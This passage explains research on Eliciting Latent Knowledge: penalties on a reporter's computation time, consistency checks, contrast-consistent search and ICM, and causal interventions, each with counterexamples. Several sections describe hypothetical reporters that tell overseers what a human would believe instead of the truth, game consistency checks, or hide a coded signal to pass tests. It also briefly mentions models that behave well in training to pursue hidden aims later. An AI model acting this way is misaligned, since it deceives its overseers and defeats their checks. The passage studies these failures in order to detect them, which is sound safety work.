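where *T* is the average time it takes to answer a question and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They could also put a fixed limit on the time. As with complexity, they could also train a separate reporter for a single question.

Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode reads the clock before and after each answer. In practice, they would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and input, so that it is differentiable and gradient descent can be used. The reporter's parameters also have to control how long it runs. An ordinary network performs the same operations on every input, so *T* would be constant and the penalty would have no effect. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of arguments for favouring fast programs, describes an alternative suggested by the researcher Paul Colognese,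 in which the penalty encourages a network to answer before running all its layers.

### Whether translation stays cheaper

The penalty selects the translator if four things are true:

1. Some training questions require inference that is expensive in the human's net.
2. The predictor has already reached the relevant conclusions in its own net.
3. Translating those conclusions takes less computation than reaching them again, however large the predictor is.
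4. No other change to the human simulator would save as much time.

The breaker can start by supposing that the predictor has 10¹³ nodes. Answering almost any question might then mean reading a great many of them, which is slow even if each one takes very little work. This would be enough for a counterexample if the human simulator always took the same amount of time, but it does so only if inference in the human's net is easy enough to do exactly. If inference is hard, the human simulator has to do the best it can, and may need more and more computation to keep matching the labels as the questions get harder.

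The table below uses made-up operation counts to compare these two situations. The translator reads 1% of the predictor's nodes and performs one operation on each. The human simulator uses 10⁹ operations on easy questions, regardless of the predictor. Hard questions get harder as the predictor improves, and take the human simulator ten operations per predictor node.

| Nodes in the predictor | Translator | Human simulator, easy questions | Human simulator, hard questions |
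|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The human simulator needs less computation than the translator on easy questions once the predictor has more than 10¹¹ nodes, but on hard questions it always needs 1,000 times as much. A larger predictor is therefore not enough to defeat the penalty, and the breaker also has to argue that the training questions are easy or that the human simulator can avoid most of its computation.

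### The encrypted message

Exact inference isn't always easy. If the vault's operator shows the camera an encrypted message, exact inference in the human's net includes decrypting it, which could take too much computation to be feasible.

But the predictor probably can't decrypt the message either, as with the operator who tried to hide something from every observer, so neither reporter gains an advantage. Christiano and colleagues doubt the penalty mainly because hard cases might be like this. The human simulator may never need to solve an arbitrarily hard inference problem to fit the training labels, and the translator may not answer any additional questions correctly.

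The penalty only helps with problems that the predictor has solved and that take a lot of computation to solve again. Whether decrypting the message is such a problem depends on the length of the key. A 10-bit key has about 1,000 possible values, and both reporters could try them all quickly. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many for the predictor to try. A 40-bit key has about 10¹², and a powerful predictor might try them all if decrypting the message improved its forecast enough. The translator could then read the decrypted message from the latent state, while the human simulator would have to repeat up to a trillion attempts.

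Even then, a bad reporter might avoid the extra computation by copying the decrypted message from the latent state and adding it to what the simulated human sees. It could otherwise work as before. It would have learned where the predictor stores one message, but not how the predictor represents diamonds. If a theft left no message, this reporter would still answer that the diamond was safe.

### What the training data would need

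Christiano and colleagues conclude that developers would have to change the training data as well as the loss. The data would need to include inference problems hard enough to slow the human simulator down, and direct translation would have to be an efficient way to save that time. They describe the ideal input for a practical attempt at ELK as one that requires as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but is easy for anyone who knows what really happened.

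For example, an operator could stage a theft that leaves twelve small traces, such as a scratch on the floor and a brief flicker of the lights. Each trace has ten possible causes, so there are 10¹² combinations, and only a few make sense as a single sequence of events. The operator knows which one occurred, so they can label the case without inference. If the predictor needs to work out the sequence to forecast the later footage, the translator can use the predictor's conclusion, while the human simulator has to find an explanation for all the traces itself.

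The breaker could reply that people solve such problems with rules of thumb rather than by trying every combination. A person might guess from the scratch that someone dragged a ladder across the room, which would explain most of the other traces. A human simulator could use the same rules, and training could store many of them in its parameters so that it didn't have to rediscover them for each question. The developers would have to find cases where these rules fail but the predictor still succeeds. They would also need harder cases as predictors improve, because translation may require more and more computation.

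Christiano and colleagues have no good method for producing such data. If they had to try, they would ask highly skilled labellers to invent difficult cases one at a time. They also suggest that checking a reporter's answers against each other could make dishonesty require more computation.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, including the one against penalising complexity. With computation time, unlike complexity, the translator has an advantage that might grow with the predictor, because a larger predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse. They can't rule out a clever dataset that makes this advantage large enough, and they leave the search for one to future research.

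### A reporter that translates only when it saves time

The penalty can be useful even if honesty isn't the fastest policy overall. Christiano and colleagues would be happy to show that the best reporter contains a direct translator, even if the reporter doesn't always use it.

The operation counts in the table suggest what such a reporter could look like. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, one training question in 100 is hard, and a reporter can cheaply recognise which ones are hard. A mixed reporter could simulate a human on the easy questions and translate on the hard ones:

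| Reporter | Average operations per question |
|---|---|
| Human simulator | About 10¹² |
| Direct translator | 10¹¹ |
| Mixed reporter | About 2 × 10⁹ |

The translator is ten times faster than the human simulator, but the mixed reporter is 50 times faster than the translator. The mixed reporter is also unsafe, because after a perfectly hidden theft the footage looks ordinary and a person would find the question easy. The mixed reporter would simulate that person and say that the diamond was safe.

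The developers could remove the easy questions, so that a reporter gained nothing by switching between methods. But every training question would then have to be hard for a human simulator, including those about uneventful days. Alternatively, the developers could try to extract the translator from the mixed reporter, perhaps with imitative generalization. This would recover only the concepts that the hard questions had forced the reporter to translate, so the hard questions would have to cover everything the developers wanted to ask about.

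The Alignment Research Center later expected a similar mixture from a different strategy, which trains a model to compress the predictor's state. It thought the best compressor would probably do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

With a limit on the slowest answer instead of a penalty on the average, a single hard question would be enough to exclude the pure human simulator. The mixed reporter would also no longer beat the translator, because both take 10¹¹ operations on their slowest questions. But the limit would not push the reporter to translate on easy questions. Colognese prefers to penalise the average for a related reason. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* explains that, under a limit on the maximum, a program could use for misbehaviour any computation left over on inputs that don't need its full allowance.

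### Speed priors

A training process that favours fast programs has a *speed prior*. Much of the interest in speed priors comes from a different problem, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese argues that such a model has to use computation to plan its deception, so a speed prior may help to prevent it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* makes a similar case for a well-tuned combination of speed and simplicity. These arguments don't directly apply to the human simulator, which doesn't need to plan anything, but several objections to speed priors do.

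Evan Hubinger collected many objections to speed priors, and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarises his list. One is that a speed prior rewards shortcuts that may fail badly on new inputs. If every thief in the training data comes through the door, a reporter can save time by checking only the door, and will then miss a thief who comes through the roof. This reporter is dishonest in a different way from the human simulator, because it may also miss a theft that anyone watching the footage would notice. The reply is that gradient descent already tends to find simple functions, so developers may be able to add some pressure towards speed without making the model generalise worse.

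Another objection comes from *double descent*. As researchers make a network larger, its performance on new data often improves, then gets worse until the network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then improves again. If smaller networks count as faster, a speed prior selects the smallest network that fits the training data, which performs especially poorly on new data. Developers could avoid this by measuring speed by depth, the longest chain of steps from input to output, instead of size, because networks with quite different depths can perform equally well.

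If the developers measured depth, a translator that has to check 10¹¹ nodes for any sign of a diamond could combine the results in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing in about 37 rounds. The size of the predictor would then be much less of a problem. But the human simulator could also examine an enormous number of possible histories at once, which takes few steps if the network's width is unlimited. The developers would have to limit the total number of operations too, and every node the translator read would again count against it.

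A speed prior may also fail if the reporter searches for a method of answering questions while it runs. A quick search will tend to find methods that are simple to specify, which are not necessarily the fastest. It could therefore find the human simulator for the same reason that a complexity penalty favours it.

The objection that bears most directly on ELK is that developers can't penalise time alone. The fastest reporter of all might be a stored table of the training answers, which would be useless on any new question. To rule it out, they also have to penalise complexity, and the translator may be much more complex than the human simulator. If *T* and *C* are a reporter's computation time and complexity, with subscripts H for the human simulator and D for the direct translator, the translator wins only if

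λ_T(*T*_H − *T*_D) > λ_C(*C*_D − *C*_H)

where λ_T and λ_C are the weights on the two penalties. Suppose the translator saves 10¹⁴ operations per question but takes 10⁹ more bits to specify. It wins as long as the penalty for one bit is smaller than the penalty for 100,000 operations. If it takes 10¹² more bits, the threshold falls to 100 operations, and at that price it may be worth storing the training answers instead. The review concludes that the human simulator could win without very careful adjustment, because the translator's complexity has no obvious limit.

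Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different trade-offs between speed and complexity, so that they wouldn't have to rely on finding the right weights. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely done something like simulating a human, so they would trust one that raises an alarm when a human wouldn't, even if all the others disagree. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

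## Checking answers for consistency

A penalty on computation time works only if simulating a human takes a lot of computation. Developers could increase the computation that simulation requires by checking whether the reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. The direct translator's answers should be consistent because they all come from the same model of the world. The human simulator's answers may not be, because it treats each input separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing there.

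A person might notice two cases with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, its answers may depend on what people can detect.

Christiano and colleagues turn this idea into a regularizer:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, and list its possible values.
2. Run the predictor on many inputs and ask the reporter for the value each time.
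3. Count the answers to get a probability distribution.
4. Have a human judge how implausible that distribution is, and add the result to the reporter's loss.

Choosing quantities at random would be inefficient, so they would rather search for the ones most likely to reveal an inconsistency.

### Two explanations for the same footage

In the worked example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some set of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

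On some inputs, the vault's actions have an innocuous-looking property X, such as reading the same memory location over and over. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns tampering a 49% probability when X is present. A human can see X but doesn't know that it matters, so they still assign tampering 1%. Both assign a real defence 1%. The predictor therefore assigns about a 50% probability to the diamond looking safe on these inputs, while the human assigns 2%.

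When the diamond looks safe, which happens in half of the inputs with X, the two possible explanations are tampering and a real defence. A human would have thought these equally likely beforehand, so the human simulator assigns each a probability of about 50%. Across all the inputs with X, each explanation therefore gets about 50% × 50% = 25%.

To find how often it reports both, start with the human's own estimate, which is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. Dividing by the 2% chance that the diamond looks safe gives 0.5%. But this is the probability of both events *given* that the diamond looks safe, which happens on only half of the inputs, so the overall figure is about 0.25%. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the overall figure, apparently leaving out this last step.)

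| Reporter | Tampering | Real defence | Both | Both, if the events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |

The simulator reports both that the vault stopped the robber and that there was tampering 25 times less often than it would if the two events were independent. This is because a human who learns that the vault stopped the robber no longer needs tampering to explain the footage. The translator doesn't infer the events from the footage, so its answers don't have this correlation.

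People can use this check without understanding X. They only need to know whether the diamond looks safe more often than they expected when X is present, and they can find out by questioning the reporter about random inputs. If the diamond does look safe more often, they penalise negative correlations between tampering and defence.

If the diamond looks safe less often than humans expected, they penalise positive correlations instead. For example, suppose a human gives each of two events a 50% chance, and so expects the diamond to look safe 75% of the time, but the predictor predicts 10%. The simulator then reports each event on about 6.7% of inputs and both on 3.3%, compared with 0.4% if the events were independent.

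The real events might not be independent either, because the vault may only have the resources to do one of them. The translator would then report a negative correlation too, but the simulator would report a stronger one whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability to a safe-looking diamond than the human does.

A harder problem is that the translator's answers will also look wrong to people whose beliefs are wrong. Someone who puts the chance of tampering at 1% may find an honest answer of 49% implausible and penalise the translator for it. The checks have to tolerate such human errors and still catch a simulator. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to define such checks in general, and have postponed the question until they have a strategy for which it is the main obstacle.

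### Provers in separate rooms

Police can question two suspects separately, asking one who drove and the other where they parked. The suspects may not have prepared a lie that covers both questions, and neither knows what the other has said. Complexity theory has a precise version of this, in which a *verifier* with little computing power questions *provers* with a great deal of it.

A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it can't convince a careful verifier of anything that takes more memory to check. Two provers who can't communicate must agree in advance on answers that are consistent for every pair of questions the verifier might ask. In general, they can't find false answers that meet this condition even in exponential time, so the verifier can rely on them for a much broader class of problems.

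Christiano and colleagues hope for a similar effect when developers compare a reporter's answers on randomly chosen inputs. The reporter has no information about which other inputs they will use, and there are too many possible inputs to process them all. Just 40 yes-or-no details would allow about a trillion different inputs. Answering honestly might then take less computation than finding false answers that are consistent across all of them.

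### A reporter that plays to the checks

The reporter only has to pass the checks that people can apply, which may be much easier than deceiving an ideal verifier. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter can always pass dishonestly. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people also seem to need other principles to choose between consistent stories. One such principle is that simple models that worked in the past will probably keep working.

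For the correlation check, their dishonest reporter works roughly like this:

1. Simulate a human to get an initial set of beliefs about the input.
2. Find a property X of the input for which a human simulator would report a suspicious correlation between two other properties.
3. Adjust the beliefs about those two properties to push the correlation the other way, without changing what the footage should show.
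4. Repeat this for enough properties that passing the checks gains more than the departures from human answers cost.

In the vault example, the reporter could claim that both events happened on 8.6% of the inputs with X, tampering alone on 20.7%, and defence alone on another 20.7%. Each event is then reported on 29.3% of these inputs, and 29.3% × 29.3% is 8.6%, so the correlation disappears. The reporter can divide up the safe-looking cases this way without finding out what happened in any of them. If it reported both events together even more often, it would create a positive correlation and score even better than the direct translator.

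Most of this work depends on the size of the human's model, which stays fixed as the predictor grows. The exception is checking whether the human over- or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe, because that seems to require running the predictor on several inputs. The breaker avoids this by giving the reporter a model of intermediate size. If this model's estimate differs from the human's, the human is probably wrong, and the reporter can adjust the correlation accordingly.

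Suppose the human's Bayes net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N*, and the predictor 10¹²*N*. If running a model takes computation proportional to its size, running the intermediate model a thousand times takes 2,000*N*. A translator that reads just 1% of the predictor takes 10¹⁰*N*, five million times as much.

Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some other check would give the translator a large advantage in computation. The breaker has shown only that one family of checks has a cheap dishonest solution, and even there, nobody has written out the checks and the cheating procedure precisely enough to confirm that it gets a low loss. (Besides using consistency to shorten the translator, developers could look at *why* a reporter's answers are consistent.)

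### Sensitivity, continuity and agreement

Entrants in the 2022 contest suggested other ways to compare a reporter's answers. Only the translator gives different answers for a safe diamond and a theft with identical footage, so one suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or change when the predictor's latent state changes.

The Alignment Research Center found that a reporter can earn this reward by using the latent state as a random seed. Suppose a human who saw the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter could add up some of the predictor's activations and answer "stolen" whenever the last digit of the total is zero. Its answers would then vary between worlds that look the same, but they would be unrelated to whether the diamond is safe. On the training questions, where the human is confident, it would still give the human's answer. This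 takes barely more computation than ordinary human simulation.

Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in answers. For example, a robber might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time with each new attempt. By the tenth, putting up the screen takes about two milliseconds and happens entirely between two frames. Almost nothing about the theft has changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator's answers hardly change. But the human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth, because it infers the state of the world from the footage, and a small change in the footage can imply a completely different world.

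To check whether similar worlds get similar answers, developers need to know when two worlds are similar. They could look for pairs of inputs where the predictor's activations are close, and ask about things that should change smoothly, such as the positions of objects. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence is a small change to the latent state but may be a large change to the world, so the honest answer should change abruptly. Developers could try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but it's unclear whether one exists in general. Even in ordinary physics, a slightly faster ball can end up somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The center knew of no definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or that makes the translator more continuous than the simulator.

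Another proposal was to train many reporters on different data or from different random starting points, and keep those that agree with the rest. This method keeps whichever kind of reporter training produces most often. If 95 out of 100 are human simulators, they will agree with each other and the developers will discard the five translators. The center thought getting even one translator into the group would solve most of the problem, since the developers could then look for the reporter that raises an alarm when the others don't.

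### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have tried much simpler consistency checks on trained language models. The best known is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS searches without labels for something in a model's activations that behaves as truth should under negation.

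The method turns each question into two prompts, *x*⁺ ending in "Yes" and *x*⁻ ending in "No". It records the model's activations at the last word and subtracts the average for all "Yes" prompts or all "No" prompts, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word itself. It then trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations, to minimise the average of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

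where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the prompt being true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rewards confidence, since a probe that always answered 50% would otherwise have a perfect score. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

CCS outperformed directly prompting the models on ten varied datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvement as moderate and notes that CCS does significantly worse than methods that use labels. The CCS loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged.

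In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued that CCS often finds something other than knowledge. The loss allows this. For any feature *h* that is either 0 or 1 for each question, a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero. This is true whether or not *h* has anything to do with truth. The probe can only use features that it can read from the activations, but there may be many of these. In the experiments, CCS sometimes sorted statements by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them, or by whether the prompt contained extra, irrelevant words.

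Whether a person watching this footage would believe a statement is another such feature. Someone who thinks the diamond is in the vault will also deny that it is missing, so a human simulator passes the negation check.

Stricter logical conditions would exclude more features, but they might exclude the model's own beliefs too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to estimate models' beliefs, pairs each belief with a second statement, and tests each pair against four inequalities that coherent probabilities must satisfy. No more than 0.206% of the pairs satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject. The probes may be partly responsible, because they assign very small probabilities to some answers. But developers who required exact coherence would have to reject almost all of the beliefs these probes estimate.

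### Labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues try to exclude irrelevant features by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples *D* and scores the labels by

*U*(*D*) = α Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*)

where *yᵢ* is the label of example *xᵢ*, *P* is the model's probability, *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can guess each label from the others, which suggests that they all express one concept. The second rules out trivial solutions such as labelling everything "true".

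One of their examples has two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code or the reverse. Logical consistency requires only that one claim in each pair be true. But a model with a concept of harmlessness can predict from "honesty is more harmless" that correct code is too, and it assigns these labels a higher probability than the opposite ones. CCS has no comparable way to tell an answer from its opposite.

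Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts by giving about eight examples random labels. It then repeatedly picks another example, gives it the most likely label, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on.

Models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on the correct labels at judging mathematical solutions (GSM8K) and spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They did better than models trained on ordinary human labels at judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task that people do badly, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM reached 80% accuracy, as did training on the correct labels, compared with an estimated 60% for humans. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based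 on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

The blog result is the most relevant to ELK, because the method recovered something that human labellers didn't know. But nothing in that task would have led the model to reproduce the labellers' mistakes instead of the truth. Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels were better for training than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern, which would be a problem in the vault if the labels matched what a viewer would believe.

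ICM can only find concepts that are *salient*, meaning prominent in how the model already understands the task. It did no better than chance on a dataset in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun, because no model could guess this preference from being asked which poem is better.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this work. It treats ICM, debate and related methods as ways to make a model's answers jointly more likely under the pretrained model. This amounts to preferring answers that have a short description, as measured by the pretrained model. The paper argues that pretrained models give the best worst-case guarantee of any available starting point. For ELK, this makes coherence a kind of complexity penalty. Like other such penalties, it could favour the human simulator, because human beliefs may be easier for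 a model trained on human writing to predict than facts that no human has noticed.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Simpler methods may achieve much of ICM's performance. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ICM's components separately. On Alpaca, a model shown one example with a random label scored within one percentage point of a model shown several correctly labelled examples. Training on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. The paper also found that the consistency rule can leak information about the right answers on TruthfulQA. The rule groups responses that share a correct label, so one obviously false response can reveal that the others in its group are false.

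They had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed their settings with the original researchers, and others they spoke to had similar problems. Someone without correct labels to measure accuracy against wouldn't know when to stop the method.

According to *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, the simple methods also stopped keeping up when the training set grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, as they gained less from the extra data than training on correct labels did. This is probably because larger training runs teach the model new things instead of only eliciting what it knows.

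In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack the convenient features of the usual benchmarks. They tested CCS and several other methods, including *bootstrapping*, in which a model's guesses become the examples in its next prompt. They didn't test ICM, but bootstrapping had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

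They added distractions to the GSM8K problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. They suggest that the character's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model. They also tested whether the methods could identify which political statements were factually correct. Every method except some combinations of many probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

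Next, they trained the methods on unbalanced data, because a company looking for malicious code would have mostly harmless examples. The data consisted of sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe. They measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one method scored above 0.75. It had learned from labelled examples of an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

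Finally, they mixed maths problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should assign high confidence to its answers on the maths and low confidence to those on the politics, but every method they tested assigned about the same confidence to both.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining CCS with labelled answers to easy questions. Both helped in some cases, but neither reliably solved any of the three problems. They note that some of the datasets are artificial, and that they left out methods that fine-tune the whole model. They could see the failures because they had the correct labels. Someone using such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways no human would notice might not learn that the method had failed until the harm was done.

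## Tying the reporter to the predictor's causal structure

Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers with each other. Developers could also look at where in the predictor the answers come from. A theft affects the footage, so a predictor that works through events in order has to represent the theft before it forecasts the footage. The direct translator can answer from the variables that represent the theft, but the human simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last. Christiano and colleagues call variables that are computed late "downstream" and find it suspicious if a reporter depends on them.

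In the example of the robber who steals the diamond behind a painted screen that later rips, the direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the screen rips, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

Christiano and colleagues exploit this difference by letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read and penalising it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is similar to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a neural network and preferring heads on the early layers.

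A reporter could get around the penalty on reading late variables by reading only the earliest ones and repeating the rest of the predictor's work itself. It could then compute the footage and simulate a human. The developers therefore have to penalise the reporter's own computation as well.

The pseudocode combines the two penalties by changing what the reporter receives. The predictor generates a possible history by drawing random numbers, ε, and using each one to set the value of another variable. Instead of the finished variables, the reporter gets ε, the earlier footage and the actions. It can recompute any variable from these, but it first has to compute everything that the variable depends on. Training then minimises

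question-answering loss + λ*T*(ε)

where *T*(ε) is the average time the reporter takes to answer when it starts from ε. This looks like the plain penalty on computation time, but under that penalty a reporter could read the finished footage for free.

### A theft that comes after the tampering

The penalty works if the predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what people will believe. The breaker's counterexample reverses that order. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and leaves no clue that a human could notice. The robber takes the diamond later, and only if nobody will find out.

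The table follows the predictor through these events, with made-up amounts of computation.

| What the predictor has worked out | Computation so far | Direct translator | Human simulator | Early-stopping reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robber gets access to the camera | 20 | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The robber makes the camera show a safe diamond from now on | 30 | Continues | Continues | Answers "safe" |
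| The robber takes the diamond | 80 | Answers "stolen" | Continues | |
| The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal | 100 | | Answers "safe" | |

The early-stopping reporter follows the predictor's computation from the beginning. It answers "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or a human will believe that it is. After the tampering, it can infer what the human will believe before the predictor has computed whether the robber will take the diamond.

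Training can favour this reporter if the shortcut ever saves time on the training data, which could happen even if every label is correct. For example, a technician might test the camera by playing a recording of the diamond, then leave without touching anything. A viewer would correctly say that the diamond is safe. The early-stopping reporter can give the same answer when the recording starts, while the direct translator has to work out what the technician does next.

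Looking for shortcuts also takes computation, but it can be worthwhile if the predictor is very large. Suppose a check with a rough, fast model of the world uses 1 unit of computation and has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 units. It saves 10 units on average. The reporter can stop even earlier if it answers "safe" whenever a human is unlikely to become very confident that the diamond is gone.

The robber might not be necessary. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault's own actions could tamper with the camera in this way, perhaps because no other kind of tampering makes the bad reporter say "safe". A search for plans that the reporter calls safe would then favour early tampering. Christiano and colleagues would still include the penalty among the regularizers they would try in practice.

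### Limiting what the reporter can read

Several entrants in the 2022 contest proposed limiting how much of the predictor the reporter can see. The Alignment Research Center found that the counterexample depends on how the activations are chosen.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read as it goes and is penalized for each one, training can again favor the early-stopping reporter, because predicting what a human will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. In the robbery, the reporter could read the activations that represent the tampering without looking for those that represent the diamond.

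Developers could instead penalise the reporter for reading activations that reveal the footage. They would train another model, a *reconstructor*, to predict the footage from whatever the reporter had read, and penalise the reporter when the reconstructor succeeded. This would penalise an ordinary human simulator. But a dishonest reporter could still get a lower penalty than an honest one by reading an activation that represents "nobody will notice anything". That activation reveals little about individual frames, whereas the activations needed to follow the robber through the building might reveal a lot about them.

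Another approach is to give the reporter a small, fixed set of activations for each question. In the Game of Life, these could describe the cells near the place and time that the question is about. But a predictor may not store each fact in a fixed place. ARC gives the example of a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language. The claim that the diamond is gone might be entry 12 for one input and entry 4,000 for another, depending on which other claims the predictor listed first. The reporter then has to search for the right entry, so the developers have to let it choose which activations to read, and this makes the early-stopping reporter possible again.

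The last option is to train many reporters and give each a random set of activations, hoping that some sets allow translation but not human simulation. There may be almost no such sets if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 activations, simulation needs ten others, and the developers hide each activation with a probability of 1 in 1,000. About 37% of reporters can see every activation needed for translation, but only about 1% of those are missing any needed for simulation. That leaves about one reporter in 270 that can translate but not simulate. If translation needs a million activations, hiding one in a million leaves about one such reporter in 270,000. Cleverer patterns of hiding might improve these odds, but ARC thought they would be vulnerable to the same counterexample as other limits on what the reporter reads.

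### Changing one answer and checking the others

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed using the reporter to make changes inside the predictor, on the grounds that a good translation should preserve cause and effect. If the reporter has correctly identified what represents the diamond, changing that part of the predictor should have the consequences that people expect from moving a diamond.

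The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure roughly like this:

1. Run the predictor on an input and let a human question the reporter.
2. Pick a question and a different answer to it, such as "Someone stole the diamond."
3. Find the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that comes after the changed variables.
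5. Ask the reporter other questions and have a human judge whether the answers are plausible.

A human simulator's answer changes only if the information it takes from the predictor changes. The smallest edit that changes the answer might make the diamond vanish from the forecast footage without changing the earlier events. The human could then notice that the reporter's account of those events doesn't explain the disappearance.

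The edits can also create cases where the human knows more than the reporter expects. Suppose the developers ask for a state in which someone has stolen the diamond but the footage stays the same. They reset the reporter so it has no record of the request, then show it the edited state as if it came from an ordinary input. The human knows from the request that the diamond is gone. A reporter that simulates someone watching the footage will answer that the diamond is safe, and the developers can penalise it.

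This is similar to having an operator tamper with the vault and label the result, but an operator can only label tampering that people know how to carry out. With edits, nobody has to stage the theft or understand how it works, so the scenario can be as complicated as the predictor can represent.

However, if the developers ask for a theft but change the wrong variables, the human will be wrong about what the edited state represents. The right edit is much easier to make if the reporter is "local", meaning that each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. As with the list of claims, there may be no such set. ARC considered several ways to define the edit for a non-local reporter and didn't think any of them worked.

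### A reporter that leaves itself a message

ARC also describes a reporter that passes the test without translating anything. It uses a small part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human watching the footage. If something has changed the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded message, such as "suppose someone stole the diamond". It then simulates a human who has seen the footage and is answering questions about that supposition.

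Suppose the message requires changing three activations, while a realistic theft would require changing 10,000. The search for the smallest edit will then produce the message. The reporter gives a sensible account of a theft and answers follow-up questions about it, although nothing in the edited predictor represents a theft. When the developers later use the reporter on a real plan, the signal is normal and the reporter simulates a human again.

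A builder could try to destroy the message by adding a little random noise to the edited state, then penalising reporters whose answers change. But the reporter could store many copies of the message. The noise might also change the events that the predictor represents, in which case the direct translator's answers should change too. The direct translator could then be penalised more than the reporter that reads the message.

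Limiting the size of the edit as well would leave less room for copies. But with the numbers above, a hundred copies take only 300 activations, far fewer than the 10,000 needed for a realistic theft, so a limit strict enough to exclude the copies would also exclude the honest edit.

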